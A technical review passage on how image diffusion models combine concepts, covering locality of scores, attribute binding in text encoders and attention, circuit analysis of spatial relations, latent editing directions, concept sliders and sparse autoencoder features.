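A similar argument applies to generators that emit tokens in sequence. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) proves that if each condition changes the probabilities only at its own positions in the sequence, one can combine them so that every position gets exactly the distribution its condition requires.

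### Drawing more objects than in training

Bradley tested the theory on CLEVR scenes, which are computer-drawn pictures of simple solids. Each model was a U-Net with 124 million weights, trained on 1.5 million pictures of one to three objects. It received the locations of objects instead of a sentence, and the test was whether it could draw more than three objects.

| Locations given in training | Ordinary network | Network forced to be local |
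|---|---|---|
| All objects, marked on a grid | 7 | not tested |
| One random object, marked on a grid | 2 | 9 |
| All objects, in a list | 3 | 9 |

Each number is the most objects a model could draw under a lenient rule. The model had to draw the requested number at least half the time and could fall short by more than two objects at most 10% of the time. It also had to pass at every smaller number.

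All three ordinary networks had the same architecture and learned from the same pictures, so the difference in their results comes from how they received the locations. The grid lines up with the picture, but in the list each location occupied a random slot, so the network had to learn which slots mattered for which pixels. The model that learned from one marked location had a harder task, because its training pictures often contained other objects that the input didn't mark. Even its score of 2 overstates its performance, since the automatic counter included objects in places nobody had requested.

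Bradley then measured locality by removing one location at a time from the input and recording how the denoiser's output changed at different pixels. At high noise, in the model that reached seven objects, each object's pixels responded almost only to that object's location. In the two failing models, pixels responded to several locations or to none. At low noise, all three models largely ignored the locations and relied on nearby pixels. Across a wider set of models, and across copies saved during training, models with more local responses tended to draw more objects.

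To test whether locality causes the improvement, Bradley changed the failing designs. The new network divides the picture into 16 × 16 cells and processes a patch of 5 × 5 cells at a time. It receives only the patch's position and the object locations inside it. It keeps only the result for the central cell. With the same training pictures, both designs reached nine. When Bradley enlarged the patches of the one-location model to cover the whole picture, it failed again, so the gain came from the restriction to small patches and not from another change in the procedure.

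The figure of nine is generous to the local models. Asked for nine objects, the local grid model drew exactly nine in 34% of pictures and ten in another 31%. The local list model drew nine or more in only 43%, below the rule's threshold, and often put objects in the wrong places. By comparison, the ordinary grid model drew exactly seven objects in 79% of pictures when asked for seven. Still, locality helps a lot. Even a local network trained only on pictures of single objects could draw five, though some merged, while ordinary networks with the same training never drew more than one.

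This is good evidence that locality is enough for generalization in these scenes. A picture of nine objects is new as a whole, but most of its patches closely resemble patches from the training pictures. The evidence that the ordinary grid model succeeded for the same reason is weaker, because there Bradley only observed that locality and success occurred together. Disrupting that model's locality and seeing whether it fails would be a more direct test.

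### When the regions are familiar but the picture is not

The equivalence holds for the true score, which a trained network only estimates. Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026) show in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* how much this can matter. They trained models on pictures of rooms that were empty or contained a couch, a second object or both. They then added the scores for the two objects, much as Doan and colleagues did. The second object was either a painting, which has its own region on the wall, or a coffee table, which has to share the floor with the couch.

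When rooms with both objects were common in training, the method usually drew the couch and the painting together, but it often failed with the couch and the table. When such rooms made up only about 1.7% of the pictures, even the couch and the painting often appeared without each other, and the couch and the table never appeared together in the samples shown. These samples are illustrations rather than counts, but an example with just two numbers gave the same result. The two numbers were exactly independent, so adding exact scores gave almost the right distribution, at a distance of 0.11 from the target, while scores learned from 10,000 examples gave a distance of 0.39.

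Soiffer and colleagues conclude that ordinary diffusion models often can't combine conditions in this way when the result lies far from the training data. Combining conditions did work with digits, but there every training picture already had a digit in each half. In the rooms, the network had to estimate the score for "couch" in pictures that also contained a painting, a combination it had rarely seen. The painting would not have affected a network that used only the couch's region. The failure is therefore what one would expect if the network had not learned a local score, and it fits Bradley's finding that training on single objects was enough only for the local design.

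### When one word affects every pixel

The word "watercolour" in a prompt changes the whole picture, so if the prompt also asks for a cat, the two conditions overlap on the cat's pixels. The colour and shape of a single object overlap in the same way, so the pixel version of the theory can't explain even the small blue triangles in the concept-graph experiments.

The regions can also be sets of colour values rather than places in the image. Bradley and colleagues combined models that drew objects of different colours and found that yellow objects combined well with blue, cyan and magenta ones but not with red, green, brown or grey ones. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Yellow objects differ from the grey background mainly in their blue values, while blue, cyan and magenta objects have blue values close to the background's. The colours that combined well therefore changed separate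 sets of values, even where the objects might share pixels.

Bradley extends this to any reversible change of coordinates, z = A(x), where x is the picture and z is a list of features. If some features describe style and others describe content, and the distribution factorizes over these groups, the same proof applies with features in place of pixels. The score for the style features then depends only on other style features and on "watercolour".

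This makes the theory more widely applicable, but the network must learn a suitable A and its inverse. It also needs a different version of A for each noise level, because noise that is independent between pixels is generally not independent between features. Bradley says it is unclear how feasible this is. Some results suggest that networks can do part of it. A model trained on scenes of one to five objects, with only their colours as input, drew all the colours correctly in 16 of 64 pictures when given seven.

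### Measurements in Stable Diffusion XL

Bradley also looked for local scores in Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), using a prompt that placed a horse at the centre, with a dog to its left and a cat to its right. The score at each location depended mostly on nearby pixels, especially at low noise. But when Bradley blanked out one word at a time, each word had nearly the same influence across the picture, so "dog" had no special effect on the left. SDXL also rarely drew all three animals in the right places. One prompt isn't enough to establish that the words' lack of local influence caused these errors, but the theory predicts that the two occur together.

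The search then moved to features. If conditions i and j govern separate groups of features, each should shift the score in a direction at right angles to the other:

dᵢ · dⱼ = 0, where dᵢ = average score with condition i − average score with no condition

Bradley compared 24 prompts about animals, art styles, foods and accessories, using the activity of SDXL's layers as a stand-in for the score in feature space. The cosine similarity between two shifts, which is 0 at right angles and 1 for identical directions, averaged 0.41 to 0.47 within a category and 0.27 to 0.33 between categories. The average within a category was 1.4 to 1.6 times the average between categories, depending on the part of the network.

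This is weak evidence for separate groups of features. The theory requires right angles, and the similarities between categories correspond to angles of about 71° to 74°. Even exact right angles would not prove that the distribution factorizes, as Bradley points out. The same comparison on finished pixels gave a ratio of 1.42, which lies within the range for the internal features, although styles and animals clearly share pixels. Wording may also contribute, since the sample prompts for animals and for art styles follow different templates, and prompts built from the same template would resemble each other anyway. Nor did Bradley alter these features to see whether SDXL then failed to combine the concepts. (Whether a network stores style apart from content is a larger question, with evidence of its own.)

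SDXL's training data is also unknown, so Bradley repeated the comparison on a Matryoshka Diffusion Model trained on 50 million Flickr pictures with searchable captions. The ratios were similar, at 1.49 to 1.68. This model drew some plausible pictures of a cow jumping over a candlestick, though a caption search found no such scene in its training data. Intuition is a poor guide to what a training set lacks, since the search did find a cat eating sushi, in a mural on a restaurant wall.

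### Concepts found in a model's own scores

In all these experiments, someone chose the conditions in advance. In *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (May 2026), Wang, Gupta and colleagues tried to find the parts in the model itself. Their method starts from one picture of an unseen combination. It adds noise at several levels and follows the model's unconditional score uphill to nearby peaks of probability, where the score is zero. These peaks look like clean pictures, and Wang and colleagues treat them as concepts. The method keeps the peaks that best match the original picture, describes each by a simple bell-shaped distribution, and multiplies the distributions together. The weights vary from pixel to pixel, so different peaks can supply different parts of the picture. The score of the product then guides the generator.

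The method was tested on coloured digits, with 40 of the 160 combinations of digit, digit colour and background colour left out of training. The generated pictures were compared with real examples of each missing combination, using a measure that is high only if the pictures are both realistic and varied. The method scored 63%, and 76% after a little further training on its own output. Guiding the generator with the most similar combinations from training scored no more than 7%.

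On photographs of faces, with 23 held-out combinations of features such as smiling and blond hair, the method scored 16%, or 25% with the further training. Simply generating close variations of the original photograph scored 20%. The method's faces were more realistic than those variations but covered less of the variety found in real faces.

These results show that a model's scores contain useful information about combinations missing from its training. They are weaker evidence on whether the model stores the parts separately, because the original picture already shows the whole combination. For the digits, Wang and colleagues report that the peaks already had the right digit, digit colour and background colour. Such a peak is closer to a complete example than to a concept like "pink". A stricter test would start from two pictures, one with the right digit and one with the right colours,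 and check whether the method could produce the combination that neither shows.

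## Where is it settled which attribute belongs to which object?

To draw "a red cube on a blue sphere" correctly, some part of the image generator has to connect "red" with the cube's pixels and not the sphere's. If the generator swaps the colours, the text encoder may have lost track of which colour goes with which shape, so the denoiser never receives a clear pairing. Alternatively, the text vectors may contain the pairing, but the denoiser's attention connects "red" with the wrong part of the image.

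### Text vectors that blend the objects

Many generators, including the early Stable Diffusion models, use CLIP's text encoder. OpenAI trained CLIP to pick the right caption for a picture from a batch. Knowing which words each caption contains, regardless of their order, is usually enough for this, because a batch rarely contains both "a red cube on a blue sphere" and "a blue cube on a red sphere". *ORCA* (Hemmat, Sanian and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies which found that CLIP matches captions to pictures much as if each caption were an unordered bag of words, and which attributed this to the training objective.

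CLIP's text encoder also works in one direction, so a token's vector can include information only from that token and earlier ones. In "a red cube and a blue sphere", the vector for "cube" can contain "red", while the vector for "sphere" can contain both "red" and "blue". *Magnet* (2024) attributed wrong colours to this blending and added a correction to each object's vector. *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings* (2024) improved binding by passing each vector and its neighbours through a learned linear map. If better text vectors alone can improve binding, the denoiser must already be able to use them.

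Hong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *TIE*, prevented tokens from taking in information from an attribute word in a single layer of the encoder. This raised the rate at which requested concepts went missing from the picture by 58.5 percentage points when done in the first layer, but by only 1.0 point in a middle layer. Masking words such as "a" and "and" in the first layer changed the text vectors 8.4 times as much, but raised the rate by only 1.5 points. The first layer is therefore important for processing the attribute, probably in part because it copies the attribute into the vectors of other tokens.

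This experiment measured missing concepts, not swapped ones. Attention in the first layer was also a weaker sign of the right pairing when Hong and colleagues compared pairs of words at equal distances, since correct pairs usually stand next to each other. Its score for separating correct pairs, such as "red" and "cube", from wrong ones fell from an almost perfect 0.98 to about 0.65, where 0.5 is chance.

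They also found that concepts mentioned late in a prompt go wrong more often, and that their vectors lie closer to the average direction of all CLIP vectors. Rotating the concept vectors towards that average raised the share of missing concepts from 27.3% to 35.7%, and rotating them away lowered it to 22.3%. Random rotations of the same size had almost no effect. The encoder therefore contributes to objects and colours going missing.

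CLIP's token vectors may still contain more information about which attribute belongs to which object than CLIP's own performance suggests. CLIP compares a picture with one vector for the whole caption, but Stable Diffusion receives a vector for every token. These vectors must retain some information about word order, since Stable Diffusion beat OpenCLIP on Winoground with the same text encoder.

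Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 add T5, a Google language model that preserves sentence structure better, but they still make binding errors. Hemmat and colleagues conclude that the denoiser receives the pairing but doesn't learn to use it well, because its training objective doesn't directly reward doing so. They added an objective that makes the denoiser's activity more similar to the features of a vision network, and used the difference between the T5 and CLIP vectors to choose which part of the activity to align. One of their models reached a GenEval score of 0.291 after 200,000 training steps, more than any comparison model of the same design reached in 400,000. The gains were largest for binding, positions and scenes with several objects. But the pictures also became more realistic, so the objective may have helped learning in general, which makes these results only modest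 evidence for the diagnosis.

### Attention that goes to the wrong object

Attend-and-Excite, a method from 2023, began a long series of repairs that act on the denoiser's attention. It changes neither the text vectors nor the weights. Before a denoising step, it calculates a loss L from the cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each image patch attends to each word. It then shifts the noisy latent to reduce that loss:

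z̃ₜ = zₜ − η · ∇L

where η sets the size of the shift. The loss is high when a noun receives little attention anywhere in the image, so the shift makes neglected objects more likely to appear. SynGen, from the same year, uses a grammatical parser to find pairs such as "red" and "cube", and shifts the latent so that both words receive attention from the same patches.

*CCG Diffusion* reports a colour-binding score of 0.38 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 0.58 with Attend-and-Excite added and 0.71 with SynGen. The U-Net can therefore use CLIP's vectors to put colours in the right places when something guides its attention. But SynGen uses a parser to work out which colour goes with which object, so its success doesn't show that the vectors contained that information. Attend-and-Excite uses no parser, so its smaller gain is more informative about the vectors, although some of that gain may come from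 including objects that the model would otherwise have left out.

Fathi and colleagues provide more direct evidence of misdirected attention. They mapped a U-Net's attention to the word "carrot" for pictures of a carrot beside an eggplant. Attention fell on the carrot when the prompt included "an orange carrot", but moved to the eggplant when it included "a purple carrot". They regard this as a property of cross-attention itself.

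However, both diagnoses predict this heat map. If the encoder has already blended "purple" into the vector for "carrot", attention may be matching that blended vector with the region that fits it best.

### Predicting an error and repairing it

Wu and Summa (2026), in *Where to Look Is Not How to Fix*, tested whether the place where a failure is easiest to detect is also a good place to repair it. They used 216 pairs of prompts, each with a common combination and a rare one, such as a red pizza and a blue pizza. For each prompt, they predicted the full text vector from the separate vectors for the attribute, the object and the context, and measured the relative error:

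R = ‖h(full prompt) − ĥ(attribute, object, context)‖ / ‖h(full prompt)‖

An index built mainly from this error perfectly separated the common prompts from the rare ones. This is partly expected, since the prediction ĥ was fitted on the common prompts. But among the rare prompts, the index also correlated (0.68) with how often the attribute came out wrong.

They then trained small adapters that changed the text vectors to reduce this error. The error fell, but the pictures didn't improve. In a comparison on six prompts, the share of the object's pixels that had the requested colour fell by 6.8 percentage points with an adapter and rose by 2.7 points when they altered the denoiser's attention instead.

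However, repairs in the denoiser do not necessarily work better. In a larger test with 52 prompts, strengthening attention to the colour word in the second half of the U-Net raised the share by only 0.6 to 0.8 points, which was not significant after correction for testing several places. Wu and Summa also note that text-vector repairs can work when researchers train them for the denoiser's objective, as the linear map of 2024 shows. Their example prompts each describe a single object, so the errors resemble the yellow banana more than a swap between a cube and a sphere. Still, the experiment gives good reason not to assume that an error is caused in the same place where it can be predicted.

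### Tokens that stand for no word

Generators usually fill short prompts up to a fixed length with padding tokens, which can also carry information. Repairs that adjust the vector or the attention map for "red" therefore rely on an assumption that isn't always true, that the information about red stays with that word. *Padding Tone* (2025) tested six generators by replacing either the prompt's words or its padding with padding from an empty prompt.

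The padding had practically no effect on the images from Stable Diffusion 2 and Stable Diffusion XL, but it did affect those from two generators whose developers had trained the text encoder for image generation. In one of them, LLaMA-UNet, the padding alone produced images closer to the normal output than the prompt's words alone did.

In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, the padding carried little information when it left the text encoder but gained some during denoising, which is possible because these models' text vectors change from layer to layer. When only the padding kept its information about the prompt, FLUX.1's pictures had a similarity of 0.72 to the normal ones, compared with 0.46 for pictures made from an empty prompt. For "two dogs writing poetry", the padding preserved some visual details but not the writing. *Seg4Diff* (2025) found that in a diffusion transformer, individual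 padding tokens attend to different regions of the image even without a prompt.

*Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* found something similar for the formatting tokens in Alibaba's Qwen-Image. With short prompts from GenEval, five of these tokens received 76% of the attention that image patches gave to text, although they carried almost no information about the prompt when they left the text encoder. For the prompt "An apple", preventing the formatting tokens from attending to the prompt inside the denoiser left the apple largely intact, but preventing them from attending to the image patches erased it within two blocks. Apparently, the word first affects the image patches, and the formatting tokens then pick up the object's identity from the patches and pass it back in later layers.

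In another test, the researchers silenced a fifth of the attention heads during the last 80% of denoising. Silencing the heads that attended most to the prompt's words barely changed the GenEval score, from 76.1 to 75.5, while silencing randomly chosen heads lowered it to 51.3. Strong attention to a word is therefore a poor guide to which heads matter, at least after the first steps. The detailed tests dealt with a single object's identity, so it is still unclear whether the formatting tokens also carry information about which colour belongs to which object.

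### The same repairs with different encoders

If weak text encoders cause the errors, rewording the prompt should help most when the encoder can make good use of the new wording. *CCG Diffusion* allows a rough test of this, because it applied the same repairs to Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has a CLIP encoder, and to Sana, a diffusion transformer whose text encoder is Google's language model Gemma 2. Its own method uses a parser both to rewrite the prompt, for example by adding "On the left side, a blue banana. On the right side, a green vase", and to guide the attention maps.

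| Repair | Stable Diffusion, colour | Stable Diffusion, position | Sana, colour | Sana, position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| StructureDiffusion | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Attend-and-Excite | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| SynGen | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| CCG Diffusion | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.45 |

StructureDiffusion encodes each noun phrase separately, which should help if the main problem is that the encoder blends phrases together. It did not improve colour binding in Stable Diffusion, and made it much worse in Sana. This suggests that blending is not the whole explanation, since the denoiser must still match each phrase to the right part of the image. The encoder could still contribute to the problem.

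Removing CCG Diffusion's added sentences about left and right lowered the colour score by 0.065 in Sana but only 0.021 in Stable Diffusion. Removing the guidance that kept each object's attention on its own side lowered the score by 0.030 in Stable Diffusion and 0.006 in Sana, though the drop in Sana was not significant.

Ambiguous sentences gave a similar result. In "the boy looks at the girl with a telescope", either child may have the telescope. CCG Diffusion rewrites the prompt as "It is the girl with a telescope that the boy looks at" or "With a telescope, the boy looks at the girl", depending on the intended meaning. Without this rewriting, the share of pictures that matched the intended meaning fell by 18.0 percentage points for Sana and by 4.1 points for Stable Diffusion, though the second drop was not significant. The original and rewritten prompts contain almost the same important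 words, so the benefit depends on the generator using word order and grammar.

The paper suggests that Sana benefits more from rewriting because a language model represents sentence structure better than CLIP does. This is plausible, but the two generators also have different denoisers. A fairer comparison would keep the denoiser's design and the training pictures the same and change only the source of the text vectors.

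### Two circuits for the same task

*Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (Wang, Fan and Pan, 2026) made this comparison with small models trained from scratch. Each of the 10,000 training pictures showed two of three possible shapes, one red and one blue, on a grey background. The captions followed the form "red square is to the lower left of blue triangle", with eight possible directions, but often left out a colour. The text could affect the picture only through cross-attention.

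Some models received vectors from T5 or CLIP. Others received only a fixed random vector for each token, with or without a code for the token's place in the sentence, so they were given no language knowledge. The table gives the results for the largest models.

| Source of the text vectors | Right shapes | Right colours | Right binding | Right relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors with word order | 88% | 93% | 86% | 84% |
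| Random vectors without word order | 86% | 90% | 42% | 21% |
| T5 | 86% | 89% | 82% | 81% |
| CLIP | 81% | 90% | 77% | 76% |

A picture's relation was scored as correct only if its binding was also correct. The model without word order, a true bag-of-words generator, had about half the binding score of the model with word order. Only half of its correctly bound pictures had the right relation, as expected from guessing, because the vectors encoded that one object was above another but not which was on top. With word order, the model reached 84% even with random vectors, so a denoiser can learn both binding and relations by itself, at least from captions this simple.

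Wang and colleagues traced how the model with ordered random vectors places the first object. One attention head in layer 2 handles the relation word. Its score for an image patch comes from the patch's position and the word's vector:

score = (W_Q · position)ᵀ (W_K · relation word)

The attention head computes its scores using learned weights for queries (W_Q) and keys (W_K). For "above", the score rises smoothly from the bottom of the picture to the top. For "below and right", the pattern of scores is the sum of the patterns for "below" and "right". This gradient appears at the first denoising step, when the picture is still pure noise. The head uses it to mark the patches where the first object should go.

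A head in layer 4 then supplies the shape. In this head, which is active mainly between steps 4 and 8 of 14, patches with the mark attend to the first object's shape word, such as "square". To check that the head uses the mark, Wang and colleagues fed it plain position vectors with and without the relation head's output. The layer 4 head picked out the right area for "square" only with that output.

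They also removed each head's contribution during generation. Without the relation head's attention to the relation words, relation accuracy fell from 67% to 33%. (The unaltered model scored lower in this experiment than in the overall evaluation.) Random placement would score roughly 30%, because the scoring accepts a diagonal position for "above", so the model had lost almost all control over the relation. Without the shape head's attention to the shape words, shape accuracy fell only from 90% to 76%, which suggests that other parts of the network also pass on shapes. Removing other heads had little effect on either score.

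In the model with T5 vectors, by contrast, hiding the relation word from the denoiser made little difference. Hiding the second object's shape word lowered accuracy for shapes, binding and relations by 50%, and hiding the first object's shape word lowered relation accuracy by 15%. T5 mixes information from the whole sentence into each token's vector. In "blue circle is to the lower left of red square", the vector for "square" therefore also contains the relation, and the denoiser gets it from there.

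Wang and colleagues described the vector for the second shape word as an average plus separate parts for that object's shape, its colour, the first object's shape and the relation. The relation part alone accounted for 12% of the variation in T5's output. It accounted for 21% after a small network at the entrance to the denoiser had processed the vectors. They then changed the relation by arithmetic:

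new "square" = old "square" − "lower left" + 3 · "lower right"

The circle moved to the lower right of the square, although the prompt still contained "lower left". The shapes and colours stayed the same. The edit added three times the usual amount, so it doesn't show on its own how much the model relies on this part of the vector with ordinary prompts. The experiment that hid the word suggests that the model relies on this part heavily, although hiding the word also removed information about the shape.

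It is less clear whether either circuit exists in a generator trained on ordinary pictures. Wang and colleagues examined PixArt-Sigma, which also has a T5 encoder, but it placed objects so poorly that only 8 of 30 object pairs gave usable results. When they hid words one at a time in a single prompt, "A dog is on the left of a human", the relation word mattered most and the nouns mattered somewhat, unlike in the small T5 model. They also found three heads whose weights could turn a relation into a position gradient, but this doesn't show that PixArt-Sigma needs them. The result supports the method of searching for such heads more than it supports the existence of either circuit.

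### Equal accuracy and unfamiliar wording

The small models with T5 and those with ordered random vectors were almost equally accurate on prompts in the training format, but their accuracy differed when the wording changed slightly. The table gives relation accuracy for the same kinds of scene in five prompt formats, with "above" standing for all eight relations.

| Prompt format | Random vectors with word order | T5 | CLIP |
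|---|---|---|---|
| square is above circle (as in training) | 84% | 81% | 76% |
| square is above the circle | 86% | 50% | 78% |
| square above circle | 82% | 61% | 76% |
| square above the circle | 84% | 40% | 77% |
| the square is above the circle | 83% | 53% | 79% |

Adding "the" before the second object cut the T5 model's accuracy in positioning the shapes from 81% to 50%. In the worst format, which also leaves out "is", it fell to 40%. Colour binding did not get worse, and in that format it rose from 82% to 93%. The model still usually gave each shape its requested colour, but it often put the shapes in the wrong places.

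In this circuit, adding "the" changes T5's vector for the second shape word, partly along the directions that the denoiser uses for relations, so the denoiser responds as if the prompt had asked for a different position. In the worst format, the first object was on average 35 pixels to the left of the second in pictures 128 pixels wide, although left and right were equally common in the prompts. A T5 model trained on more varied captions might well learn to ignore "the".

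The CLIP results suggest that a model's reaction to new wording is not enough to identify its circuit. Hiding words showed that the CLIP model, too, takes the relation mainly from the second shape word. In a smaller version, removing two attention heads pushed relation accuracy towards chance. The CLIP model thus reads relations much as the T5 model does, yet adding "the" did no harm, making it as robust as the model with random vectors.

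Two models learned from the same pictures with the same denoiser design, one using T5 to encode the text and the other using ordered random vectors. Hiding the relation word had little effect on the T5 model, while blocking a single head's access to that word disabled the model with random vectors. Good performance therefore doesn't show whether the text encoder or the denoiser worked out the relation.

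## Do objects and attributes have their own directions or features inside the network?

Wang, Fan and Pan moved a circle from one side of a square to the other by adding and subtracting parts of a text vector. If generators represent other concepts in the same way, "smiling" or "red" would correspond to a direction in the network's activity, and a researcher could add it to any picture:

h′ = h + α · v

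Here h is the activity at some layer, v is the direction and α is the strength. If the idea is right, tests should show that the same v works on different pictures, that a larger α gives more of the property and a negative α less, and that adding two directions changes both properties and nothing else.

### Smiles in the bottleneck

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, looked for such directions in U-Nets trained on portraits, dogs, churches and bedrooms. A U-Net shrinks its input to a coarse grid and then enlarges it again. The researchers changed the activity at the coarsest point, the bottleneck, but not the weights.

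To find a shift Δh that adds a smile, they used CLIP, which turns both pictures and texts into vectors. They searched for the shift that minimised

1 − (ΔI · ΔT) / (‖ΔI‖ ‖ΔT‖)

where ΔI is the difference between the CLIP vectors of the edited and original pictures, and ΔT is the difference between those of "smiling face" and "face". The result is zero when the picture changes in the same direction as the text. A second term discouraged unrelated changes.

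A shift in the denoiser's bottleneck that was found using one face also made other faces smile. A shift found in the denoiser's output distorted the other faces. Scaling the bottleneck shift changed the smile gradually, even in the negative direction, which was not used in training. Shifts for several attributes could also be added at once.

This is good evidence for a smile direction, but weaker evidence for the general claim. In nearly all the other experiments, Kwon and colleagues used a small network to calculate the shift from each picture's own activity, so one vector didn't have to work for every picture. The shift also covers the whole grid, which may help with portraits, where the mouth is usually in about the same place. CLIP supplied the target, and the method turned churches into factories and temples, which the training pictures did not include. A successful shift therefore doesn't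 prove that the generator already had the concept.

*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) added support by finding that a difference vector added in the bottleneck produces a smile without the special sampling procedure Kwon and colleagues had used. That procedure applied the shift to the estimate of the clean picture but not to the remaining noise, and it makes the edit stronger.

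Some information bypasses the bottleneck, however, because a U-Net also has skip connections, which carry activity directly from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) points out that this makes it unclear which part of a diffusion model should count as its latent space. If researchers find no direction for a concept in the bottleneck, the network may still have one elsewhere.

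Other researchers doubt that the directions are straight lines. *SphereEdit* (2026) notes that linear edits often change more than one property. For example, editing lipstick also alters skin tone. It represents attributes as directions on a sphere, and reports that "old" and "young" are roughly opposite and that many other attributes lie nearly at right angles. *RemEdit* (2026) argues that curved geometry explains the stability of bottleneck edits better than linearity does. The linear and curved views agree for small edits, because a short step along a curve is almost straight, but they should differ when α is large.

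### Sliders and mixtures of words

*Concept Sliders* (2023) describes a way to give a generator a dial for a chosen property, such as age. It adds a small adapter to some of the network's weight matrices:

W′ = W + μ · B · A

B and A are narrow matrices, so their product has far fewer adjustable numbers than W. μ is the slider's position. A slider is therefore a direction in the network's weights rather than in its activity.

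A slider can learn from words or from pictures. In the version with words, as *FreeSliders* (2025) explains, the training target combines the original network's noise estimates for a neutral, a positive and a negative prompt. For age, these could be "a person", "an old person" and "a young person". The adapter learns to make the change by itself, without the extra prompts. For properties that are hard to describe, the slider learns from pairs of pictures, A before the change and B after it, by minimising

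‖ε̂₋(A) − ε‖² + ‖ε̂₊(B) − ε‖²

where ε̂₋ and ε̂₊ are the noise estimates with the slider at its negative and positive ends, both made from noisy versions of the pictures.

The success of sliders shows that a small, scalable change to the weights can control a property. Training creates that change, so this success doesn't show that the generator already had such a control. *FreeSliders* also describes switching on a slider's adapter only after a chosen denoising step, so the slider's effect depends partly on when it acts.

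With Concept Sliders, a person has to choose the property. *SliderSpace* (2025) instead starts from a single prompt, such as "toy", finds the main ways the generator's pictures for that prompt differ, and turns each into a slider. This is better evidence about the generator because the variation comes from the generator itself, but the directions only describe how its pictures vary and don't show how the network stores "toy".

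Conceptor, a method from *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models* (Chefer, Lang and colleagues, 2023), looks for the ingredients of a concept among other words. It takes pictures that Stable Diffusion drew for a concept and learns a replacement for the concept's text vector,

w = Σ αᵢ · wᵢ

where the wᵢ are the vectors of words in the model's vocabulary and only a few of the weights αᵢ are large. The training rewards a mixture that lets the model reconstruct the pictures. For "a president", individuals such as Obama and Biden dominated the mixture. For "happiness", it combined words such as "family", "laughter" and "friendship".

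So a concept that has its own word may depend heavily on a few examples. But Conceptor shows only that the mixture produces similar pictures. The network may process "president" quite differently from the mixture and still draw people who look like Obama.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

All these methods except SliderSpace start from a concept that someone has chosen. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for recurring directions in recorded activity and leaves the naming until later. It consists of an encoder and a decoder:

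s = σ(W_enc (h − b) + c)

h′ = W_dec s + b

The encoder turns the activity h into a list of feature strengths s. W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and σ sets most strengths to zero, in one common version by keeping only the k largest. The decoder then rebuilds the activity as h′, a weighted sum of the columns of W_dec, each of which is the direction of one feature. Training minimises ‖h − h′‖².

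There are usually several times as many features as numbers in h, because a network may represent more concepts than it has neurons. It can do this as long as few of those concepts are active at once.

Suppose that the activity at an image patch has only two numbers, and that the autoencoder has learned three features, "red" = (1, 0), "round" = (0, 1) and "apple" = (0.6, 0.8). For simplicity, the offsets are zero, the encoder scores each feature by its dot product with the activity, and k is 1. If the activity is (1.3, 1.5), the scores are 1.30 for "red", 1.50 for "round" and 1.98 for "apple". The autoencoder keeps "apple" and returns

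1.98 · (0.6, 0.8) = (1.19, 1.58)

which is very close to the original. However, 1.3 · "red" + 1.5 · "round" would have matched it exactly. The patch may belong to a red ball, and the autoencoder would still report an apple because it can use only one feature. The features that researchers find therefore depend on how many the autoencoder may use at once, as well as on the generator.

### Features in SDXL Turbo

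In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that can generate an image in one step. They ran 1.5 million prompts and recorded the vector that each of four transformer blocks in the U-Net added to the activity at each of 256 positions. For each block, they trained an autoencoder with 5,120 features, four times the number of entries in each vector.

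The table shows the share of the variance in the activity that the reconstruction explains. It also shows the similarity, as measured by CLIP, between ten pictures that strongly activate the same feature or neuron. For comparison, random pictures score 0.57, and pictures from the same prompt score 0.89.

| Block and its suggested role | Variance explained, 10 active features | Variance explained, 20 active features | Similarity, features | Similarity, neurons |
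|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1, composition | 74% | 79% | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| mid.0, unclear | 59% | 67% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| up.0.0, local detail | 64% | 71% | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| up.0.1, colour, texture and style | 67% | 74% | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Features are more specific than neurons, though the difference is small in the middle block. Surkov and colleagues had GPT-4o describe the composition block's features from example pictures, and its descriptions included glasses, sneakers and indoor plants. To test the descriptions, the researchers generated pictures from the 100 prompts that best matched each one. On average, the feature was active in at least one part of the picture for 60% of these prompts, compared with 6% of random prompts. Where the feature was inactive, the description may have been poor or the picture may not have followed the prompt.

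They also switched features on and off during generation by adding a feature's direction to the activity at chosen positions. Adding a "tiger texture" feature put stripes on a pirate's face. In the two later blocks, changing a feature's strength altered pixels two to five times as much inside the region where the feature was active as outside it, but the difference was much smaller in the composition block.

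The researchers gave the model an empty prompt and kept only one feature active in the composition block. The resulting picture matched the feature's description almost as well as pictures that normally activate the feature, with a CLIP score of 0.19 compared with 0.21. Random pictures scored 0.12. GPT-4o had not seen the generated pictures when it wrote the descriptions, so this is good evidence that many of these features influence the picture content that GPT-4o described.

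The reconstructions were too rough to use for this. Replacing the composition block's output with its reconstruction from ten features changed each pixel by an average of 65 out of a possible 765. Surkov and colleagues therefore kept the original activity and added directions to it.

The same features also worked in the full Stable Diffusion XL, which draws in many steps, but guidance complicated matters. Adding the tiger feature to both the run with the prompt and the run without it made the stripes disappear. The guidance formula suggests why. If the feature shifts both noise estimates by δ, the combined estimate shifts by

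(1 + w) · δ − w · δ = δ

whereas adding it only to the run with the prompt gives a shift of (1 + w) · δ. A feature can therefore look powerless because of where a researcher adds it.

### Features in diffusion transformers

In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 sparse autoencoders on two fast diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, varying the layer, the type of autoencoder and the preprocessing. One autoencoder explained 99.97% of the variance but used only 1.5% of its features. Subtracting the average activity before training usually led the autoencoders to use more of their features.

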